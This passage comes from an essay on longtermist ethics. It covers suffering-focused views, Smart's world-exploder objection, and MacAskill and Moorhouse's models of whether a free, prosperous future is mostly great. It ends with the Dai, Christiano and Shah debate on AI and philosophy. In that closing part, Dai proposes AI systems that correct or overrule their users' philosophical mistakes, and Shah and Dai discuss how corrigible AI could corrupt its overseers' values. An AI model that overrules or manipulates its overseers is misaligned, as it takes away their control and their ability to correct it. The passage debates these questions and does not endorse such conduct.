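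Pearce assumes that silicon robots don't feel pain, but he calls the reason an unsolved mystery. If he were wrong, editing genes would do nothing to relieve the robots' suffering. There is similar uncertainty about which animals feel pain. *Wirehead Hedonism* imagines that the world's last unpleasant experience might be a precisely datable event, "perhaps a minor pain in an obscure marine invertebrate", but dating it would require knowing which invertebrates feel pain.

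Humanity may also have to act before it resolves the uncertainty about digital minds. Dai lists threats to the welfare of AI systems among several dangers and thinks humanity probably can't reduce them all to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Treating every possibly sentient process as sentient could divert effort from beings that do suffer to software that feels nothing.

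### Comparing one being's suffering with another's

Even planners who knew which beings suffer would have to decide whose suffering to prevent first. Specialists disagree about the welfare of animals that people have farmed for thousands of years. Knutsson (2019) reports how two of them rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. F. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, an expert on animal welfare, nearly agreed about hens in cages, at −8 and −7. But Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3 and Shields gave them −8, so they disagreed about whether such a life is good or bad. A digital mind with no nervous system or familiar behaviour would be much harder to rate.

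Ord argues that merely giving suffering extra weight is incoherent, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If the unit is moral importance, he says, a unit of each matters equally by definition. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* answers that felt intensity could serve as the unit, and that weighing the two equally also requires a common unit. Benthamite, in a short video, suggests building the happiest possible brain from a fixed number of particles, calling its happiness one unit, and using the same number of particles to set the unit of suffering. These replies make the weighted view coherent, but they don't give a planner any measurements. Using the particle method, for example, would require knowing what the happiest possible brain is like.

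It is also unclear where suffering begins. Vinding takes suffering to be an overall bad feeling, so a bittersweet moment may not count. Knutsson says he has never noticed having an experience that was better than neutral. If he calls an hour at a spa pleasant, he means that it contains less discomfort than usual. If we classify experiences Knutsson's way, Pearce's gradients of wellbeing would seem to run downward from neutral, and the creatures guided by them would suffer mildly much of the time. Pearce and Knutsson could therefore disagree about whether the same world still contained suffering.

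Some philosophers would minimise something other than painful feelings. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases his version of negative utilitarianism on frustrated needs. In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, Fricke (2002) finds no satisfactory way to give pain priority over pleasure but thinks two views based on preferences deserve further study. The choice matters greatly because a painless death ends a person's suffering but frustrates the wish to go on living.

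### Whether to expand into space

A civilisation that cared only about suffering would still have to decide what to do with the galaxies within its reach. It might find suffering creatures there and help them, or it might spread suffering to places that had none. Vinding cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, who argue that a population spread across space would probably be continually at war.

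Knutsson gives several reasons why staying on Earth might not be safer. If aliens expanded instead, they might cause more suffering than we would. If humans died out, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which have numerous offspring that mostly die young, and no one would be left to help them. A new species might also evolve on Earth and expand in our place. But a civilisation that never leaves its planet can't spread suffering beyond it, and a successor species might not have time to evolve before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

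Knutsson doesn't weigh these possibilities, and nobody has good figures for them. But the balance between them could matter more than everything the plan achieves on Earth. Suppose that expansion would create 10 units of suffering and has some chance of preventing 30. It is worthwhile if that chance is above one in three and harmful if it is below. Observation may settle the parts of this uncertainty that concern astronomy and biology, but it alone won't settle which alien processes would count as suffering.

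### Smart's world-exploder

R. N. Smart asked what a negative utilitarian should do with a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race. Using it would prevent all future human suffering, so the theory seems to make it a duty, but Smart thought most people would call the act wicked. In 1955, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for a view of his own. Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, still counts it among the most important challenges to negative utilitarianism.

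BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* replies that nobody could plan and carry out the end of all life painlessly, since even contemplating it would cause distress. This reply is weak if the aim is to minimise total suffering, because that distress would be tiny compared with the suffering of countless future generations. Knutsson's points about wild animals and aliens are better practical replies, since they suggest that ending human life might increase suffering. He also notes that people have strong reasons to compromise with others if they want to achieve their aims.

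Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, is open to the same sort of objection. If someone could kill everybody and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing was slightly greater, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. This would hold even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering, or if the replacements suffered more than the victims had but were happier by a larger margin. Knutsson finds this worse than Smart's case because killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots a gunman, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, while killing to create more happiness is not.

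This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian who uses Smart's objection. It does not answer people who reject both theories because they think killing everyone would be wrong whatever the consequences. They can still give priority to suffering, since, as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, many philosophers combine this priority with other values that would forbid destroying the world.

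Extinction would be the simplest way to satisfy the strict view, but it would also be the worst mistake if that view were wrong, because nobody would be left to correct it. If people instead abolished suffering as Pearce proposes and later discovered that they had misunderstood what is good, they could still change course. Even a planner who thought the strict view very probably true would therefore have reason to keep a civilisation going while any doubt remained, and this plan relies on what that civilisation learns later.

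### Ord's other criticisms

Ord's remaining arguments are that happiness counts for more than these views allow. He imagines a joyful utopia with no suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Someone who thinks that only suffering counts would not care whether this happened, which Ord calls callous. The view that happiness only breaks ties is hardly better, because it implies that it would be right to give up all that joy to spare one inhabitant a pinprick.

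The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that words like "lose" make readers imagine disappointed people, though by assumption nobody in the second world is disappointed. It argues that it would be fairer to start with no world at all and choose between creating intense bliss and creating beings who are never troubled by anything. Then it isn't obvious that choosing the untroubled beings would wrong anyone. This framing removes a source of bias, but many people will still have the intuition that bliss is better.

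Ord argues against the view that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. He considers a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. With a thousand steps, and each pain 1.1 times as bad as the next, agony would be about 10^41 times as bad as a pinprick. Since some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, a vast but finite amount could outweigh agony.

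The Center objects that Ord assumes value adds up like ordinary numbers. Knutsson (2016) had also faulted him, in an earlier reply, for making strong claims without sufficient caveats. But the argument doesn't need numbers. Suppose that, at every step, enough people with the slightly milder pain would be worse than one person with the stronger pain. Then, following the steps down, enough pinpricks would be worse than one person's agony. Anyone who denies this conclusion has to say that the claim fails at some step, or that it is unclear where it fails. The Center takes something like the latter position when it denies that there must be a sharp threshold. That position is consistent, but it is a substantial philosophical commitment, and the planner would still have to decide which experiences are above the vague threshold.

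Ord's strongest argument, in his view, is that people willingly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. If everybody wanted to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, he argues, a negative utilitarian would have to forbid a trade that benefits everyone. The Center replies that people often go to the gym or the theatre to avoid worse feelings, such as boredom or poor health, and that choosing a trade doesn't prove it is good for them. It adds that happiness at one moment doesn't make suffering at another moment any better. The disagreement depends on this last claim, since people who think of a life as a whole will side with Ord, while those who consider each moment of experience separately may not. A planner can't leave the question open, because the strict view requires a particular answer to it.

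### If happiness also counts

If happiness has value of its own, extinction is again far worse than the best feasible future, and a plan to end suffering can be scored on the original scale. A universe with no minds scores 0. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, a happy Earth surrounded by billions of unused galaxies scores only slightly more. Filling those galaxies with beings who don't suffer but are only mildly content might yield a tenth of the possible happiness and score 0.1. Pearce's gradients of bliss might score much higher, but only if his successors worked out which minds to create and how many.

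Ending suffering would still be a great achievement, because futures can be worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a future so full of misery that it scores −0.5. Replacing it with one that scores 0 raises the expected score by 0.1, and people who give suffering extra weight would count the gain as larger. The figures would also differ on views that limit the total good and the total bad separately. On total utilitarianism, though, a plan that only removes suffering can't score above 0.5 unless most of the universe also contains something good.

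## Whether a free and prosperous future would already hold most of the value

One plan is to make everyone rich, safe and free, and then let people live as they like. This demands less philosophical understanding than filling the universe with Fun Theory worlds or abolishing suffering, which require knowing what to build or what to remove. If it captured most of the value, present-day understanding would be enough, because nobody would have to settle what wellbeing is or how many people there should be.

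Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this kind of future in *No Easy Eutopia* and call it "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, and science advances without putting the world at risk. Nature on Earth has recovered, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and freedom are basically sufficient for a mostly-great future.

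### Why many people would call it nearly ideal

The inhabitants of common-sense utopia can disagree about what matters most. Some can pursue pleasure and others achievement or worship, so the future does fairly well by many standards without anyone deciding which standard is right.

An easygoing liberal can also accept that the present world is in a terrible state. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to a person who has severe chronic pain but is otherwise content with their career and relationships. That person's life is going badly, but curing the pain would make it close to ideal. The same could be true of humanity if scarcity and conflict are its main problems and technology is about to end them.

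Intuitions about gambles suggest the same. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Their own intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, and most people's probably would too.

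However, this preference shows only that common-sense utopia scores above 0.1 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. To call it mostly great, people would also have to prefer it to a coin toss between those two outcomes. Many presumably would, but perhaps only because they think gambling with humanity's survival is wrong, not because of how good they judge the outcomes to be. MacAskill and finm conclude that the intuition is mistaken in any case.

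### Losses that nobody would notice

One reason for their conclusion is that societies can go badly wrong without knowing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived among some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. By many moral outlooks, the present is a catastrophe too. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery every year, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

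These outlooks can't all be right, but if any one of them is, most people are overlooking something terrible. The examples are weaker evidence about common-sense utopia, because most of them involve victims and common-sense utopia has very few. Its failures would mostly be good things that never came to exist, and an easygoing liberal may reply that an absence wrongs nobody. So the argument depends on the claim that a missing good can make a future much worse even if no one in it has cause to complain.

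A free and prosperous society could still miss most of the possible value if its population stayed small. A galaxy full of flourishing people might be billions of times more valuable than the same kind of society limited to our solar system. Yet expansion might not benefit the people who already exist, so they would have little selfish reason to want it.

A larger population isn't better on every theory, either. Suppose the same resources can support either one billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. People in either world could be glad to be alive and see nothing wrong. Under total utilitarianism, the smaller population is worth 100 billion units and the larger is worth 500 billion. Under a critical-level theory, a person's contribution to the total is their wellbeing minus some positive threshold. If the threshold is 10, the smaller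 population is worth 90 billion and the larger is worth −500 billion.

The length of lives raises a similar problem. If each additional century adds less to a life than the one before, total utilitarianism implies that many short lives are better than a few very long ones, whereas on a critical-level theory a happy but very brief life may be a loss. MacAskill and finm also mention impossibility theorems, which show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. The correct theory therefore conflicts with at least one of them, so people could easily reject it by mistake.

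By definition, digital minds hardly suffer in a common-sense utopia, but this leaves most questions about them open. If people own these minds as they own software today, the minds might be content but still far worse off than they could have been. Perhaps switching one off kills it, or owning one is wrong even if it enjoys its work. Giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake. They could multiply quickly, become most of the electorate and run society. On a view that gives special importance to human values, that would lose nearly all of the future's potential value.

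Mistakes about wellbeing could lose as much value, since a universe of constant bliss and a universe of rich, active lives may each be worth little on the theory that favours the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill also stress this danger, and freedom does not remove it, because free people might choose the less valuable kind of life or ban the more valuable kind as unnatural. They might also be impatient. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year gives a benefit 500 years away less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight of the same benefit today, and might use up resources that would have done far more good later.

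Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a psychological reason why an ideal society nevertheless seems within reach. People often believe that one more achievement would make their lives almost perfect, then want something else once they have it. Our descendants might do the same after every improvement to society, and eventually admit that the ideal had been much further away than it looked. This is a reason to distrust the intuition behind easygoing liberalism. But if people's standards rise whenever they get what they want, their later dissatisfaction isn't good evidence that society is still far from ideal.

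### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use numbers to illustrate the idea that value is a product of independent factors, so that one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. The factors might include happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A footnote in MacAskill's series gives the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021 because one score is 0.03.

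Suppose there are five factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, a mostly-great future needs a product above 0.24. The chance that a product of five such factors exceeds *v* is

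1 − *v* × (1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *v*.

For *v* = 0.24, *t* is about 1.43 and the chance is about 1.5%. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile in this example, but they define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. Using that definition raises the threshold to 0.32, which only about 0.6% of futures reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, say below 1%, in a world where people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. An "easygoing" view makes such futures likely. By this test the five-factor model is fussy, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody has measured the factors, and they present it as a toy model. If each factor ranged from 0.8 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, more than nine futures in ten would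 be mostly great.

The model also describes unplanned futures, whereas the sufficiency claim is about a plan based on present-day understanding. A planner may get several factors right on purpose. If the planner secures a perfect score on three of the five factors and leaves the other two to chance, the probability of passing 0.32 rises from 0.6% to about 31%. With only one factor left to chance, it is about 68%. The model therefore shows that the answer depends on how many important questions remain open, but it doesn't show that today's understanding is insufficient.

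The assumption that the factors are independent also matters. A society wise enough to get one factor right would probably do well on others. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as with independent factors, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. In the comments on the summary, finm notes that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor's average.

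Another weakness is that the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. A civilisation that filled the galaxies with suffering animals or abused digital minds would surely score below zero on most views. If one of the five factors ranged from −1 to 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the average would be zero. But if several factors could be negative, two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and a cruel and unfree civilisation might count as good. A better model would have to subtract evils separately. MacAskill explains that the series focuses on making good futures better but isn't an argument against work on preventing astronomical suffering. In unpublished work he estimates that evils such as suffering should weigh about four to ten times as much as comparable goods. He currently suspects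 that improving good futures usually has higher priority, though he is far from certain.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, raised a different problem in the comments on the summary by MacAskill and finm. If value is the product of very many factors, improving some of them leaves many others wrong. Multiplying the future's value by ten might raise it only from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best possible. Shulman thinks much more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would reliably get things right, and the main danger is that a catastrophe, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship, interrupts this process.

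MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. With a hundred, an average future would score about 10^−30 and a few improvements would hardly matter, but with five, someone could greatly improve a society that had got all but one right. He accepted Shulman's argument for worlds where future people come to hold the best moral views. He rejected it for worlds where success is easy only because the correct moral theory is easygoing, because full success may not be worth the same on an easygoing theory as on a fussy one. They disagreed about where effort does the most good, and Shulman did not argue that an unplanned free society would get the factors right.

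### When value grows in proportion to resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also avoid listing possible mistakes by asking how the best attainable value depends on the resources a civilisation controls. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, this value is proportional to resources. A future's score is then the share of resources it uses, multiplied by how efficiently it uses them compared with the best possible use. A civilisation that used 80% of the galaxies and got 60% of the possible value from each would score 0.48 and narrowly fail to be mostly great. One that made ideal use of the Milky Way alone would score about one in 20 billion.

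Efficiency is the harder requirement. On a linear view, what happens in one large region doesn't change the value of what happens in another. So there is probably one best arrangement of matter, and the ideal future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a short experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think value per unit of resources is probably "fat-tailed", meaning that a few uses of resources are enormously better than nearly all the others. Suppose the best use produces 100 units per star and an ordinary good life produces 5. A universe full of ordinary good lives would then score 0.05, and about 47% of the stars would have to switch to the best use to raise the score to 0.5.

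The evidence for fat tails is weak. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all have fat tails, but none of these measures intrinsic value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few hours of love or a few seconds before an epileptic seizure could be worth years of ordinary life. They admit that both were probably exaggerating. In a preliminary survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of intensity are unreliable, and the survey didn't measure the resources needed to produce the experiences. If a mind that feels twice as much needs twice the computing power, moderate pleasures may produce as much value per unit of computing power as intense ones.

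Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that someone who is unsure whether the tail is fat should expect it to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one and a 90% chance that it is twice as good. On average, the best use is then about 102 times as good, which suggests that ordinary uses capture about 1% of the value. But the average share that ordinary uses capture is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 45%. The argument therefore depends on whether we measure value in units of an ordinary use or of the best one, as in the two-envelope problem, where the expected gain changes with the unit.

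Linear views are fussy even without fat tails, because on these views achieving most of the value requires using most of the galaxies, and common-sense utopia might occupy a single solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one possible exception. If the best use of resources were to look for a way to create infinite value, or to bargain with civilisations elsewhere, even a total utilitarian might get diminishing returns, since the most promising attempts would come first.

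They set aside two further possibilities. The first is that value might grow faster than resources, which would be fussier still. If it grew with their square, half of the galaxies would yield a quarter of the value. The second is that value might grow ever more slowly but without limit, which they find less plausible than a view with a limit, and also fussier. But on such a view, a small part of the universe could still hold a large share of the value. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of inhabited stars, a galaxy with 10^11 of them would be half as good as a universe with 10^22.

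### When value has a limit

Linear views rank a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will reject this ranking and may prefer a bounded view, on which value can't exceed some finite limit.

A simple formula for such a view is *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the amount of good in a future, measured in common-sense utopias around single stars. One such utopia has the value 0.5, nine together have 0.9, and no number of them reaches 1. So a single common-sense utopia is already on the border of being mostly great, as easygoing liberals would hope. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most ways of completing the view make it fussy again.

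If the limit on value applies to the whole universe, it has to include whatever aliens have achieved. Suppose other civilisations have produced 1,000 units of good, humanity can add at most 1, and the universe's value is *x*/(*x* + 1,000), where *x* is the total number of units. Without us the value is 0.5. Adding one unit raises it by 0.000250 and adding half a unit raises it by 0.000125, so half the contribution brings half the gain. This is because a short stretch of the curve is almost straight. The universe is probably so large that humanity's whole contribution covers only a short stretch, which would make the view linear in practice and just as fussy as a linear view.

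**A limit on humanity's contribution.** The view stays easygoing only if it ignores the aliens and limits just the difference that humanity makes. This leads to strange choices. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One option adds 6 either way, so the total will be 6 or 16. The other adds 17 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the total will be 17 or 6. The second option must be better for the universe, because it gives the same chance of 6 and replaces 16 with 17. But the view ranks the first option higher, because a certain contribution of 6 counts for more than an even chance of contributing 17 or −4. This ranking violates a principle called stochastic dominance.

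**Adding goods and evils separately.** The view must also combine good with bad, and one method is to apply the formula to each and subtract. The value is then *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), with *g* units of good and *b* of evil. Ten units of good and one of evil are worth 0.909 − 0.5, or about 0.41, which is less than the 0.83 of five units of good alone. This method makes the total extremely sensitive to evil. If a civilisation fills 10^22 star systems and one of them is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, the good has a value of almost 1 and the evil subtracts 0.5, so the future falls just short of mostly great. For comparison, one part in 10^22 of the world's present wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

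This comparison slightly overstates how narrow the target is, because it assumes that the best feasible future contains no evil. When *g* is enormous, the value is about 1/(1 + *b*). If the best feasible future contained nine star systems' worth of evil, its value would be 0.1, and a future with fewer than 19 would be worth more than half as much. On this formula, a mostly-great future can contain at most about twice as much evil as the best feasible one. Careful planners might meet this strict standard if they could recognise evil.

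Limiting how bad things can get also causes a problem. A future with 1,000 units of evil and no good has a value of −0.999, and a million more units of evil would lower that by less than 0.001. On this view, a hundredth of a unit of good would therefore outweigh all that extra suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible that there is no such limit. But if the value is *f*(*g*) − *b*, two star systems' worth of evil would make even a universe of bliss worse than extinction.

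A higher limit on value would make the view less sensitive to small amounts of evil. Under the formula *x*/(*x* + 10^20), for example, 1% of the 10^22 stars is enough to reach half the limit. A civilisation with half a percent of its stars given over to evil would still score about 0.66, and one that used every star at only 2% efficiency, without any evil, would score about 0.67. Both would keep most of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to higher limits in general. They argue that the higher the limit, the closer the view comes to being linear, and that it loses its original appeal because common-sense utopia around one star would again be worth almost nothing. This is a fair reply to people who adopted a limit in order to defend common-sense utopia, but someone who arrived at a limit for other reasons could keep the higher one.

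**Adding them jointly.** The other method subtracts evil from good and then applies the formula, so the value is *f*(*g* − *b*). Ten units of good and one of evil are then worth *f*(9), or 0.9, which is more than five units of good alone. This view is easygoing, and may be too easygoing, because a civilisation with joy around 60% of its stars and equally intense misery around the other 40% would score almost 1. It also has what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a scale-tipping problem. If a million galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of evil, the value is 0, and adding a common-sense utopia around a single star raises it to 0.5.

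If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, this view may also favour extinction. For example, if the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best.

OscarD, a commenter on the summary, proposed a version without the scale-tipping problem. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of the number of people that levels off as the number grows. If good and evil are balanced across two million galaxies, one more happy galaxy barely moves the average, so the value barely changes. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had first proposed the simplest view of this sort, and agreed that it solves the problem. But he objected that it still has to ignore the rest of the universe, makes the value of one region depend on what happens in others, and probably makes near-term extinction look good. OscarD accepted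 these as important weaknesses and said they were partly why he favoured total utilitarianism.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible part of the possible range. The problems they find with these views are serious, but a theory isn't unlikely just because it occupies one narrow branch of a classification. Linear views, which occupy another branch, also imply things that most people find hard to believe.

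### Combining the theories

Since nobody knows which of these views is right, a planner might give some credence to several and average the results. As an example, Moorhouse and MacAskill take three utilitarian views and give each an illustrative probability of one third. The second and third have the same upper limit on value, and the third has no lower limit and adds goods and evils jointly.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
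|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, across the three views. It therefore counts as mostly great, even though it is almost worthless on one of them.

This result assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view, which the views themselves don't require. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by 10,000 changes none of its own recommendations, just as measuring in millimetres instead of metres doesn't change which of two walls is longer. But it gives the view 10,000 times as much influence on an average across views.

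Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest finding a common scale by comparing the views in pairs. Neither the unbounded view nor the view bounded only above limits how bad a future can be, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. This means multiplying all the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000. The best future seems equally good on the two bounded views, so their numbers stay as they are. The best feasible future now averages (10,000 + 1 + 1)/3, or 3,334, and common-sense utopia averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87. Common-sense utopia's score falls from 0.53 to about 0.0003, even though each view is considered just as likely as before.

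The scale also affects which risks are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two policies. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the near-best future and the dystopia are treated as the best and worst feasible futures, the table's numbers give the cautious policy an average value of 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. After the rescaling, the cautious policy averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667.

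They reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the first scale would have had to respond by giving the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions about outcomes of a fixed size, which seems absurd. They think a statistical method, which gives every view the same spread of value across possible outcomes, is more plausible. It rates the cautious policy only slightly above the other. Under this method and the pairwise one, the unbounded view has more influence over choices among good futures, so they think a fair compromise is itself fussy.

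This conclusion is less secure than the arithmetic. The pairwise method relies on a judgement that two theories agree about evils, and someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter about such agreement has no reason to multiply by 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention an argument for giving unbounded views very little influence, which is that a supporter of such a view, before learning what the world is like, would want influence mainly in worlds where someone could create far more value than in ours, and might trade away influence here to get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call comparisons between theories "very thorny" and avoid strong conclusions. An easygoing liberal who wants to show that common-sense utopia is good enough would first have to settle this philosophical question about scales.

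### Whether to aim at a narrow target

Even if only a few futures are mostly great, aiming straight for one of them may not be the best approach. A society that tries for the best future and misses might end up worse off than one that steadily fixes its most obvious problems. The two approaches can conflict if reaching the best future requires making things worse first. Concentrating power in a few hands, for example, might slightly raise the chance of an ideal future but greatly raise the chance of a terrible one.

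MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to a specific vision today would be a great mistake. He would instead aim for "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. Such a society would probably face very little existential risk, let many moral outlooks flourish, make collective decisions carefully and keep many possible futures open. Common-sense utopia could be a good starting point if its inhabitants kept learning and were willing to change course, but its success would then depend on what they came to understand later.

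Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a more basic objection to longtermists in general. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Anyone ranking possible futures therefore has to guess what people will find out and come to value. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly allow for this, since they define the best feasible future from the viewpoint of someone much better informed than we are, so their scale makes sense even if nobody can use it yet. But Popper's point counts against confident scores, high or low, including the low ones they expect for a merely free and prosperous future.

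## Whether the missing understanding would come without special effort

If our present understanding isn't enough, people might still learn the rest before they commit the galaxies' resources to any particular use. Christiano held roughly this view. He agreed with Dai that humanity must reach philosophical maturity eventually, but he didn't think the first advanced AI systems had to supply it.

Christiano usually takes AI deferring to humans to mean deferring to people who may deliberate, learn and modify themselves, or who may build an AI with greater philosophical competence and put it in charge. He knows of few people who want AI to defer forever to humans with their current knowledge. Early AI systems would then only have to leave people in control and free to learn. People would also have plenty of time, since on Ord's figures a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the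 galaxies.

Dai replied that most people wouldn't use this freedom to reach philosophical maturity. They might corrupt their own values. Our values work tolerably in familiar circumstances but may fail in strange ones, much as a program that looks for the most catlike image can end up with noise. With AI help, people could search just as hard for whatever appeals to them most, come to want something worthless, and be unable to recover. Or they might stop at a level of understanding that satisfies them and never see a need to put a better philosopher in charge. Dai made this last point about larger universes, but people could also stop before they understand enough to capture most of the value in ours. He also worried about catastrophes along the way, such as creating so much suffering that nothing later could balance it.

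Dai therefore wanted the first advanced AI systems to be good at philosophy, or at least to improve at it as their other abilities grow, so that they could correct their users' mistakes. Christiano answered that there are many ways to get people to do what they wouldn't choose. He didn't see why an AI that overrules people about philosophy is a more natural choice than one that overrules them about how to deliberate. Dai thought the two were nearly the same, because how to deliberate is itself a hard philosophical question.

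Much depends on how often a mistake would be permanent, and neither of them gave a figure. Suppose that philosophical maturity is a hundred steps away, and that at each step a civilisation has a 1% chance of getting stuck for good. It then has a 37% chance of reaching maturity. If the risk is 0.1% per step, that chance rises to 90%. Ordinary errors hardly matter in this model, because a civilisation that keeps learning can correct them.

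### Five ways to get the philosophy right

Dai set out the alternatives in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He knew of five ways in which a world with advanced AI might get its philosophy right:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
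3. The AI learns to reason philosophically from humans, or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and humans spend thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with help from AI.
5. AI systems remain "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction and help their users get what they want. Enough users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

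Other people had suggested the long pause and the corrigible AI systems, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. But he thought human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate would probably spoil any of the five. He guessed the philosophical work would take at least a hundred years.

One commenter suspected that Dai was arguing from a lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people search for solutions for some time and find only difficult ones, this is useful evidence that the problem is difficult. The commenter agreed but added that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, became the most precise theory in physics even though its mathematics is still inconsistent. Perhaps people could make similar progress with AI without settling every philosophical problem. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists could check their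 predictions by experiment, whereas a civilisation that fills its galaxies with the wrong kind of mind may never discover the mistake.

Rohin Shah, who was most optimistic about corrigible AI, debated it with Dai at length. Dai objected that such systems could still corrupt people's values, either by accident or because someone used them to manipulate others. Shah regarded deliberate manipulation as a problem of incentives, which policy might solve. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to know that values can drift by accident, and he expected a corrigible AI to take care once they had made this clear to it.

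Dai doubted that the overseers could be so careful. Companies compete for customers, so their AI systems will probably serve whoever uses them, and then the users have to be cautious too. If the systems answer to the companies instead, the companies gain tremendous power, which also corrupts people. Even an AI that stops to ask its overseer a question may do harm if the question changes the overseer's values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back such questions until it had helped people develop a theory of value corruption. He also hoped that the overseers would hold most of the power, so that careless users would mainly hurt themselves.

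Even on Shah's account, the understanding wouldn't come entirely by itself. It would take overseers who care about the right questions, know about value drift and avoid risks. Shah wanted people to think about how to make sure such overseers exist.

### Present agreement and past progress

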